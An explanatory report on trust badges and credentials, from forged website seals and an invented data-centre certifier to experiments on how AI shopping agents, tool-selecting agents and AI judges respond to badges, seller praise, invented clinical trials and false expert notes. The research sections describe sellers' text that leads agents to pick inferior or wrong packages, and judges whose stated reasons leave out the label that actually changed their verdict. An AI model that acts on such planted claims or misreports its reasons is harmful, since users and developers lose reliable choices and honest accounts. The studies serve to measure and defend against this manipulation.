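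An attacker could then find the flaw by getting a seal for his own site, recording the scanner's requests and sending them to the vulnerable site. This is much less work than scanning thousands of sites, since one company's scan used up to 180,000 requests.

The seal company has no good way to prevent this, because leaving the seal in place misleads visitors and removing it helps attackers. The only solution the researchers could see was for the owner to fix the flaw within the few days' grace that most companies allow. They therefore argue that companies that allow no grace period, perhaps because they think this is stricter, do their customers a disservice.

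### Copied seals

A forger doesn't have to apply for a badge or pass a test, so even a moderate number of forgeries can make a good badge much less informative. Suppose 50% of good sites and 5% of bad ones have a genuine badge, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If a fifth of the other bad sites copy it, the share of bad sites displaying it rises to 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 24%, and the ratio falls to about 2.1. A reader who can recognise the copies still gets a ratio of 10.

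A badge is easiest to copy when it is only a picture. *Security Assessment of E-Tax Filing Websites*, a 2006 survey by Sharma and Yurcik, found that some trust symbols on American tax-filing sites had no link for verifying them. The IRS, the American tax authority, encouraged its partners to display an "e-file" graphic, but anyone could put it on a web page, so the graphic did not show whether the IRS had approved a site. Taxpayers could instead check for the company in the list of partners on the IRS website.

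A seal that links to the certifier's real website can also mislead. Van Goethem and colleagues found that a phishing page could display a working seal from any of the ten companies by using the seal of the site it imitated. A visitor who clicked on it would reach the seal company's real website and read that the seal was valid, which was true only for the imitated site. To detect the fraud, the visitor would have to compare the domain name shown there with the one in the phishing page's address bar. The check marks on npm packages are safer in this respect because the signatures behind them belong to particular files.

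### The Uptime Council

Someone who wants a certificate can also invent the certifier. In October 2024, a federal grand jury indicted Deepak Jain, the head of a data-centre company in Maryland, for allegedly doing this to win a contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, the indictment alleged that Jain created an entity called Uptime Council, which claimed to inspect data centres, and drafted letters in its name that gave his own data centre a Tier IV rating, the highest for reliability, availability and security.

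The name was easy to confuse with that of the Uptime Institute, which does issue Tier IV certifications (IT Brew, 2024). The SEC paid Jain's company about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018. During that time the data centre had problems with security, cooling and power, all of which were covered by the standard mentioned in the letters.

The criminal case did not go to trial. Under a deferred prosecution agreement filed on 21 January 2026, Jain must pay the SEC $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and do 150 hours of community service, according to the SEC's internal watchdog (SEC OIG, *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC*, 2026). Prosecutors normally drop the charges if the defendant complies with such an agreement.

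In August 2026, Jain and his company, AiNET, also agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle civil allegations. Peoples Gazette's *AiNET, CEO settle with U.S. SEC over submitting claims* (2026) reports that the government alleges Uptime Council was not an operating company, that it never inspected the data centre, and that the centre did not meet even the Tier III standard the contract required. Both cases ended in agreements, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. These allegations go further than those against Delve, which concern real accounting firms that may not have done their work.

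If the allegations are right, the SEC could have discovered the problem by checking the certifier as well as the certificate. It could have asked the Uptime Institute whether it was connected to Uptime Council, or asked other data centres whether Uptime Council had ever inspected them. Calling a phone number on the letter would have been much less useful, because someone who invents a certifier can also set up a phone number for it and answer the calls.

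### Real filings as false credentials

Fraudsters can also use a real public record to appear legitimate. On 27 August 2026, the SEC sued 38 purported investment advisers, alleging that they had done this with its own filing system. They had filed as "exempt reporting advisers", firms that advise only private funds, such as hedge funds. These firms don't register with the SEC, but they must file Form ADV, which the public can read on a government website. The SEC does not review their abilities or qualifications.

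According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), the 38 gave addresses in Colorado where they had no presence, and phone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to unrelated businesses. Much of the information in their forms was identical or nearly identical to that in many other supposed advisers' forms. They said that one of two accounting firms had audited their funds, but neither firm appears in any public register of accountants. Some of the advisers' websites displayed a fake certificate of registration with the real file numbers the adviser had received when it submitted its form.

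These are allegations, and the SEC has since removed the 38 advisers' filings from the public website. The SEC (2026) obtained a default judgment in June 2026 in an earlier, similar case against a company called AI Financial Education Foundation. Courts grant default judgments when a defendant does not respond.

Looking up the file number could have made an investor who didn't know what the filing meant more confident in the fraud, because the search would have led to a real filing, under the right name, on a government website. SEC staff explain in an investor alert that exempt reporting advisers may not advise individuals, and that the SEC doesn't issue certificates to any adviser. A member of the public who received an offer from one of these firms could therefore have recognised the fraud from the firm's status in the SEC's search tool. Checking the phone numbers and the auditors' names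 would have given further clues.

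## How shopping and tool-choosing agents respond to endorsements

A person who doubts a badge can open the certificate, look up the certifier or compare web addresses. An AI agent that picks a product from a page of listings may do none of this, so it matters how strongly the badge affects its choice. Researchers can measure this effect by changing the badge but not the product.

### A badge handed out at random

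Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to run experiments on shopping agents. The agent saw eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four, and was instructed to choose a good one for a typical person. The shop had no separate product pages, so the agent had to decide based on the listings alone.

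The researchers used Amazon listings to make 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types. In each version they shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added three tags at random: "Sponsored", a notice that only a few items were left, and "Overall Pick".

"Overall Pick" is a platform endorsement, not a third-party certificate. ACES assigned it to products at random, so good and bad products were equally likely to have it (a likelihood ratio of 1), and any effect on the agents' choices had to come from the tag itself. The agents had no way to know that the tag was assigned at random.

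To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard description of how people or machines choose among several options. It gives each product j a score,

U_j = β_tag × tag_j + β_price × ln(price_j) + β_rating × rating_j + other terms

where tag_j is 1 if the product has the "Overall Pick" tag and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms cover the position on the page, the number of reviews, the other two tags, the product itself and chance. Leaving out the chance term, the probability that the agent chooses product j is

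P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

Adding the tag therefore multiplies the odds of selection by exp(β_tag). For Claude Sonnet 4, β_tag was 1.060, so the tag multiplied the odds by exp(1.060), or 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. The tag raises those odds to 2.89 to 9, which is a 24.3% chance (2.89 / 11.89).

The same model shows how much more a seller could charge for a product with the tag without losing sales. The price can rise by a fraction r until the two effects cancel out:

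β_tag + β_price × ln(1 + r) = 0

Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient is −1.623, so r is exp(1.060 / 1.623) − 1, or 92%. Dividing β_tag by β_rating gives the tag's value in stars.

| Effect of "Overall Pick" | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of selection becomes | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that cancels it out | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating increase with the same effect | 0.22 stars | 0.10 stars | 0.35 stars |

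The agents' response depended on the label. "Sponsored" lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%. A low-stock notice had little effect on two of the models and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. The agents seem to have treated "Overall Pick" as the shop's judgement and "Sponsored" as advertising, which is correct but incomplete.

On a real Amazon page, the tag would carry some information, because Amazon gives it to products with high ratings, good prices and quick shipping. But the agent can already see the rating and the price. If it credits the product for both a high rating and the tag, it counts much of the same evidence twice. That leaves quick shipping, which would hardly justify paying 65% to 138% more.

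The same agents sometimes overlooked a real advantage. In a separate test, one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical listings. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a different listing in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 15.1%.

The effect does not depend on how the badge looks. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain text list, like those a shop's software might send to an agent, and "Overall Pick" still brought a large advantage. The advantage shrank considerably when they told the agent to ignore position and put price first. In such a list, the badge is only a field named "overall_pick" with the value "true", with no picture or link.

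These were models from 2025. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name three newer ones, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, in a later poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They report that a platform's promotion still significantly raises a product's chance of selection, but they don't say by how much.

Badges also increase demand among human shoppers, as Allouah and colleagues point out, but only the direction of the effect is comparable. Retailers' tests of the buySAFE seal, for instance, measured whether visitors to one shop bought anything at all, while an agent in ACES had to buy one of eight products. Still, the three models' responses differ so much that most of them must be stronger or weaker than people's.

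ACES did not include a third-party label such as "ISO certified" or "SOC 2". An agent would often see such a label in text written by the seller, and several experiments have tested how sellers' wording affects agents' choices. In ACES, a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping.

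### Praise in a tool's description

Providers of tools for AI agents can praise themselves freely in their own listings. Wang tested how much this helps by giving two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tools that could handle it. Both tool descriptions stated the same function and were about the same length, but one also contained a phrase of praise, a combination of four such phrases, or a checkable specification. Wang ran every pair in both orders because the models chose the first tool far more often when the descriptions were identical.

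| Addition to the description | Example | Change for nano (points) | Change for mini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
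| All four together | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

With all four phrases, nano chose the praised tool in about 96% of trials, compared with 53% when neither tool was praised. For mini, the share rose from 47% to 90%.

A checkable specification did no better than a single superlative. The models had no way to check either before they chose, so both were just statements by the provider, and a resolution of 9 km helps only a user who needs one. Giving specifications no extra weight can still look like a mistake, because a provider who lies about a specification is easier to catch than one who calls a tool "world-class", so bad providers should be somewhat less willing to do it.

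The phrase most like a badge, "Vouched for by well-known software architects", had a modest effect, which was not statistically significant for nano after correcting for testing several phrases at once. Wang also tested the phrases on three kinds of task held back until the analysis was settled. There, the four phrases together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single phrase had a significant effect. This test was too small to detect effects much below 16 to 26 points, so it doesn't rule out smaller effects from single phrases. All of these results are provisional until independent raters finish checking that the praise contains no factual claims.

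An earlier experiment also suggests that a respected name alone influences models less than a boast does. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description. The table shows how often each model used each tool correctly. A model could use both tools or neither, so the two shares may not add up to 100%.

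| Added sentence | GPT-4.1, tool with / without it | Qwen2.5-7B, tool with / without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Trusted by Google." | 59.3% / 44.6% | 37.8% / 37.8% |
| A claim to be the most effective function, which "should be called whenever possible" | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |

Google's name made GPT-4.1 moderately prefer a tool but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen could still be influenced, since it strongly preferred the tool with the boast. The claim "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" affected both models in much the same way as Google's name.

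Praise does the most harm when it leads an agent to choose a tool that can't do the job. Wang tested this by praising the worse of two tools. Neither model ever chose that tool when it didn't cover the country or language in the request, however much it was praised. But when the tool's numerical limit was too low, praise made both models more likely to choose it. Nano chose it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with all four phrases of praise, while mini's share rose from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the request involved a 300 MB file, and nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB half of the time even without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so the contrast needs confirmation.

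### Invented evidence against a known brand

A more specific claim of authority can have a much larger effect. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) studied this with skincare products and three models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They began with lists of ten products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

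Chu and Hou then offered the models just two products, one from a famous brand and one from an invented brand. With equal ratings, the models chose the invented brand 6.0% of the time. When it was rated 0.1 stars higher, they chose it 64.3% of the time, so even a small rating advantage usually outweighed the famous name.

In the next test, the two products were equal again except for the invented brand's description, which now said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that its efficacy was "validated in peer-reviewed clinical trial (n=120, p<0.01)". There was no such trial. The invented brand won 73.3% of these contests (95% confidence interval 58.9% to 86.7%), compared with about 4% without the claim.

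The claim had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. This estimate comes from interpolating between the invented brand's share of choices with an extra 0.1 stars (64.3%) and with an extra 0.2 (76.7%), since the claim gave it 73.3%. By the same method, the claim was equivalent to a price cut of 15.3% or nearly twice as many reviews. The star estimate is within the range for "Overall Pick" in ACES, although the products and models were different. Anyone can invent a clinical trial, whereas a seller has to get the "Overall Pick" tag from the marketplace.

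Chu and Hou also tried a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The table shows how often the invented brand won.

| Claim in the description | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Formulated with dermatologist input" | 13.8% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
| Dermatologists and a clinical trial | 55.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| A Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and a 97% recommendation rate | 8.8% | 92.5% | 100% |

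The vague claim in the first row had little effect on any of the models, much as "Trusted by Google" had little effect on Qwen. The clinical trial claim may have worked better because a sample size and a p-value look like evidence, though a seller can make them up as easily as any other claim.

Claude's choices of the invented brand fell from 55.0% to 21.2% when Chu and Hou used the most impressive version, which combined the clinical trial with claims about popularity. GPT-4o-mini's choices of the brand rose to 91.2%. Chu and Hou suggest that Claude treated the combination as too good to be true. Such suspicion would give users limited protection, because a dishonest seller can make the more modest false claim. The pattern is tentative because they tested only three strengths of claim.

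The experiment made it hard for the models to dismiss the claim. They were told to choose by description, price, rating and number of reviews, but the two products differed only in their descriptions and brand names, and the models could not look up the trial. A shopper might also give the claim some weight, because inventing a clinical trial is illegal in many places and most sellers presumably don't do it. The models' mistake was to give so much weight to a trial with no title, author or journal.

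### When every rival makes the claim

A seller can falsely write "clinically proven" at almost no cost, without paying the fee or risking the refusal that an applicant for a seal faces. Unless somebody punishes the lie, it is profitable even if it brings in only one extra customer.

Other sellers can do the same, so Chu and Hou reused the lists of ten products and gave the clinical-trial claim to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands. The real brand always kept its neutral description.

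| Invented brands making the claim | Recommendations for the real brand | Average for each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

When only one invented brand made the claim, it got four-fifths of the recommendations. When all nine made it, each got less than 1%, and the real brand's share returned almost to its original level. But an invented brand still needed the claim, because in 1,414 trials where only some of the invented brands made it, the models never recommended one that didn't.

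Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does better by making the claim whatever the others do, though all nine together would do better if only one made it. Wang uses a simple mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion about praise for tools. With two tools, a provider gains from using praise unless it costs more than 82% to 92% of the traffic its tool would normally get. If both providers use praise, their shares become equal again.

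The real brand's recovery is odd because it never made the claim. If the models had believed the trials took place, they should still have preferred the nine products with clinical evidence to the one without it. They may have been looking for whatever set one product apart, and once the other nine all made the same claim, only the famous name did. Or they may reasonably have become suspicious on seeing nine trials with the same number of participants and the same p-value. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

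An honest new brand with no clinical evidence is worst off. Whether it admits this or says nothing, it loses to brands that lie, even when lying helps them only a little. TRUSTe's seal attracted weak applicants because applying was easy and profitable for them. A brand that claims clinical evidence doesn't even have to apply, and it is rewarded when the agent chooses its product.

### A valid signature beside a false claim

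An agent that learnt to distrust sellers' claims might rely instead on something it can verify, such as the cryptographic signature on a software package. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested whether a signature helps an agent choose between two packages for the same job.

In one example, a package called connreef was updated in August 2026 and has 4.2 million downloads a week. Its competitor, poolwarden, was last updated in June 2025 and has 61,000. Poolwarden's publisher falsely claims in the package's description that poolwarden is the maintained successor to connreef and that connreef "was frozen upstream", meaning that its developers had stopped working on it. The agent installs poolwarden, even though the false claim doesn't instruct it to.

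Louck and colleagues first tested each of two models on 90 such cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 90, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, chose it in 66. Without the false sentence, neither model chose it in any of the 90 cases.

They then attached a valid signature in 72 cases. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in 69, compared with all 72 when there was no signature. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In 36 of the 72 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the false sentence.

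That reason is wrong because a signature shows who published a package, not whether the publisher's statements are true. The publisher of poolwarden did release it, so the signature is valid, and it would be just as valid if the package's description were false. Honest and dishonest publishers can both sign their own packages, so the signature's likelihood ratio for the claim that connreef has been abandoned is about 1. Like npm's check mark, the signature is strong evidence only of where the files came from, but the model used it to support the claim about connreef.

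The signature should, if anything, have made the agent more careful, because it confirmed that the statement about connreef came from a competitor with an interest in making it. But when Louck and colleagues explicitly presented each description as its own publisher's statement, the false sentence still succeeded in all 72 cases, and the model repeated who had said it before acting on it. The shoppers who trusted the VeriSign logo without knowing what it stood for made a similar mistake, though nobody has given people and agents the same test.

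The experiment does not show that signatures make lies more convincing. The false sentence worked every time without a signature, so adding one could not have raised the rate. The 36 replies suggest that a signature might make a lie more convincing in harder cases, but the reasons a model gives for a choice are not always what caused it. The researchers also recorded only which package the agent chose, not how strongly it believed the sentence.

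False sentences were much less effective when they contradicted something the agent could see. In a version with product listings, the agent was told to choose by star rating, and the dishonest seller added a sentence disputing what the displayed rating meant. This changed 4 of 59 choices, or 6.8%. The same model then tried shopping scenarios from an earlier study, where the seller falsely claimed that a competing product had been discontinued. The listings had no field that could confirm or refute this, and the claim changed 39 of 75 choices, or 52%.

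Most third-party certificates make claims that an agent can't check from the page. It can compare two ratings or two prices, but nothing on the page would confirm or contradict "independently audited". If agents treat such a label like other claims they can't check, it could have a large effect on their choices whether or not a certificate exists.

### How much models differ

Some models were far harder to mislead than others. Louck and colleagues tested the false sentences on several models, giving each a command to install a package and recording which package it named. GPT-5.5 named the dishonest publisher's package in none of 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 named it in 43. In a separate comparison of 13 models, the rate of choosing the wrong package ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model. Larger and newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus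 5 chose the wrong package in 10 of 24 cases, a higher rate than four smaller models.

A model's performance in one experiment is also a poor guide to its performance in another. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They replaced the top search result with a page that promoted a particular brand, appeared to come from a respected institution and included made-up credentials. They counted how often the agents recommended the brand across 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

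Four of their 13 models also appeared in the experiments by Wang or by Chu and Hou.

| Model | Forged institution in search results | Claim in a seller's description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | recommended the brand in 0% of cases | chose the brand with the invented trial in 55% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | recommended the brand in 0% of cases | chose a tool 24 points more often when it was "vouched for" |
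| GPT-5.4-nano | recommended the brand in 6.8% of cases | chose a tool 7 points more often when it was "vouched for" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | recommended the brand in 27.3% of cases | chose the brand with the invented trial in 99% |

The columns measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. But two models that never fell for a forged institution in a web search were easily swayed by a seller's own words. One likely reason is that a search agent saw up to nine other results beside the forged page and could search again, while the other agents had only two descriptions to compare. The questions and products also differed, and no experiment has yet varied only the amount of other evidence while keeping the claim and model the same.

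## How AI judges respond to claimed authority

Labels showing who wrote or approved an answer changed AI judges' verdicts in most experiments that tested their effect. Such labels should matter less to an AI judge than to a shopping agent, because the judge can usually read the whole answer it is scoring, while the agent has to choose from listings.

### Exchanging the labels

A developer gives the judge a prompt containing the question, one or more candidate answers, a rubric (the criteria to apply) and instructions on how to present the verdict. A label, if there is one, is an extra sentence in this prompt. The judge returns a score or the number of the better answer, often with a short reason.

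In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added made-up labels, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", after each pair of responses. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for judges of creative writing.

The judge compared each pair of answers twice. The two answers had different labels, and only the labels were swapped for the second run. If labels had no effect, the judge would pick the first answer equally often in both runs. On ELI5, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and the second was labeled "unknown source", but 44% when the labels were swapped. The verdict shift is the difference, 18 percentage points.

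The paper defines the verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but this difference is a slightly different quantity. Let b be the share of pairs in which the judge picked the expert-labelled answer both times, and c the share in which it picked the other label both times. Then

reported shift = b − c

share of verdicts that flipped = b + c

The reported figure is therefore a minimum, and at least 18 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts depended on the label.

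| Labels compared | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over AI | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| AI over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that the judges ranked experts above other humans, humans above AI, and AI above unknown sources, but the evidence is uneven. With 100 pairs, a shift of four or five points could be chance even if every changed verdict went the same way, although all four figures for AI over unknown sources point in the same direction. Experts' place at the top depends on one model and one set of questions, and the judges never compared an expert answer directly with one labelled "human".

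A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and more kinds of label. Its expert result repeats the GPT-4o figures above, so it does not confirm them independently. The table shows the percentage-point shifts for short stories and how often the judges' reasons mentioned the label.

| Judge | Human over AI | Reasons that mention it | Educated over uneducated author | Reasons that mention it |
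|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |

The judges responded mainly to labels that suggest competence or up-to-date knowledge. Answers labeled as written in 2025 beat answers labeled as written in 1950, by 30 points with GPT-4o on ELI5. Swapping "male" and "female" moved verdicts by at most six points, in no consistent direction.

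All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

### Reasons that leave out the label

*The Silent Judge* found that none of the judges' reasons mentioned a label, so a developer who read them to check for the influence of labels would have found no sign of it. The judges wrote that the chosen answer was clearer, more fluent or more complete. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the model had already given its verdict when it began to justify it.

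An AI judge's stated reasons don't reliably show whether a label affected its verdict. On the ELI5 questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons when the labels gave it, yet swapping those labels moved its verdicts by only three points. A label can also affect the verdict without appearing in the reasons. Running the judge again with the label changed or removed is a much better check than reading its reasons.

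In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content. In one condition, they attached a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The models' explanations changed even when their verdicts did not. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a substantial share of the explanations moved towards wording that suited the label, and the empty badge had about as much effect as meaningful labels.

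The results for the verdicts themselves are harder to interpret. With an ordinary prompt, the verdicts moved in the direction the true labels favoured. When the researchers swapped the labels, the verdicts hardly moved the other way, although a judge that followed labels would have moved both times. The pattern would also fit a judge that picked the first summary more often once any labels appeared. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

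### Endorsers of rising rank

If models respond to authority, a more senior endorser should influence them more. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested this on 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions and did not judge anyone else's answers. Each question was followed by an endorsement of one answer, attributed to a person with one of four ranks. The endorsed answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

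The clearest results came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without an endorsement.

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorsement was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
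| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A wrong endorsement from a first-year student lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while one from a physician lowered it by 35.6. The model also became more certain of its answers when the physician was wrong, so its confidence could not have been used to spot the errors. Oddly, the paper's detailed results show that a student's correct endorsement lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, although its text describes that effect as near zero.

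Mammen and colleagues also conclude that models trained to reason step by step are just as susceptible, but their method does not really test this. They read each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, without letting it write out any reasoning. One reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored only 25.7% on MedQA without an endorsement, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

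*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) supports the main finding with different questions. The opinions shown to models were no more often right than wrong on average, but they swayed models much more when they supposedly came from human experts than from friends or other language models. The models were not simply favoring humans, because when a friend and another model disagreed, those that changed their answers sided with the other model more often than with the friend.

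### A job title among six voices

In a system of several AI agents, an endorsement may reach both the agent that writes the answer and the judge that scores it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated its effects on the two. Four small open models each answered a question, read the opinions of six named people and answered again. In half the trials, one of the six had a title such as "team leader" or "research director".

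The researchers used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each final answer supported a particular wrong answer. They call the average "false endorsement." On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, false endorsement was 0.142 when the models answered again without seeing any opinions.

| What the six people said | Nobody had a title | One person had a title |
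|---|---|---|
| All gave the right answer | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Half right, half wrong | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 0.255 | 0.397 |

The title made a wrong answer much more persuasive when the whole group agreed on it, but had almost no effect otherwise. When everyone was right, false endorsement was already low, so the title could reduce it only slightly. That does not explain why the title had so little effect in mixed groups, where it could have strengthened either side.

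These figures describe the models that wrote the answers. Guerra and colleagues also tested judges by having six models score identical answers with and without seeing the six opinions. Mistral 7B tended to give higher scores after seeing correct opinions and lower scores after seeing wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed on the TruthfulQA questions. A developer could not correct for the opinions by adjusting every judge's scores by the same amount. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the titles on the judges.

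### Newer judges

Experiments on 2026 models also find large effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge scored sets of 20 story ingredients that it or another model had picked from a common list of 200. The models wrote no text of their own, so a judge could not recognise its own style.

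The prompt described each set as either the judge's "own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while the set's true source had no significant effect. All ten judges scored sets higher with the "own" label, by about 0.2 to 0.65 points. Compared with their scores for unlabeled sets, most judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's.

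The researchers repeated the test with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A label can therefore change what a judge expects of a piece of work as well as how favorably it rates the work.

An authorship label claims no expertise, so it gives only indirect evidence of how judges respond to authority. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their judges scored other AI agents' work on tasks such as fixing software or reorganising files, and could check the facts by reading the full record of what the agent did, running code and querying databases. For every task, a program had established whether the agent succeeded.

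The researchers first asked each judge for a verdict without any outside opinion. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Across five sets of tasks and four judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b), the note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success, but failed the work because it would "defer to the expert's judgment". In Brown and colleagues' study, a panel of three language models classified 67% of Claude Sonnet's wrongly overturned verdicts and 75% of Claude Opus's as this kind of deference.

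The judge in that example named the expert openly, unlike the judges that compared two answers, so anyone reading its reasons would have seen the problem. Reading the reasons would have helped less in other cases. One judge confirmed that an agent had met every stated requirement of a text-editing task, then marked it down for failing to make its commands "meaningful", which was not a requirement.

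Notes that asserted a fault had much more effect on the judge than notes that asked it to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Notes from a domain expert had the most effect and notes from an earlier AI judge the least. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than irrelevant text of the same length. These comparisons used only Sonnet 4.6.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between any two source labels in how AI models rated the logic of news comments. They asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the comments from 1 to 5. People gave comments with faulty logic an average of 3.35 when they believed a human had written them, compared with 2.53 when they believed an AI had.

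The models may have done better because their task was narrower. They rated one comment at a time on a specific question, whereas a judge comparing two stories has to decide what "better" means, which leaves more room for a label to influence the decision. Nahar and colleagues also did not use an expert label, so their result does not contradict the experiments where authority mattered. It shows that labels do not always affect a judge, and that people can be more susceptible than models.

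The newest judges in these experiments date from spring 2026. Newer models may behave differently, but capability alone is not a reason to expect them to be safer. Brown and colleagues found that the Claude models were about as susceptible as the open ones.

### When deference is right

A judge can be right to give some weight to an expert. Experts are right more often than other people, so an expert label that is true and relevant has a likelihood ratio above 1. The labels in the label-swap experiments were as uninformative as the random "Overall Pick" tags, but the judges could not detect this.

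The MedQA figures show how much depends on whether the label is true. Suppose that a physician is right with probability q, and equally often on easy and hard questions. With the physician's endorsement, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy would be

92.4% × q + 18.7% × (1 − q)

The model would do better than the 54.3% it achieved alone if the person claiming to be a physician is right more than about 48% of the time. A physician who is right 90% of the time would raise its accuracy to 85%. But if the person is only pretending to be a physician and guesses among the four options, they would be right 25% of the time, and the model's accuracy would fall to 37% even though the prompt would look the same.

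A credential's relevance matters as much as its truth. A real research director may know nothing about whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, one of the questions Guerra and colleagues used. The preference for human authors is hard to defend as a use of evidence when the judge can read both stories and only has to say which is better.

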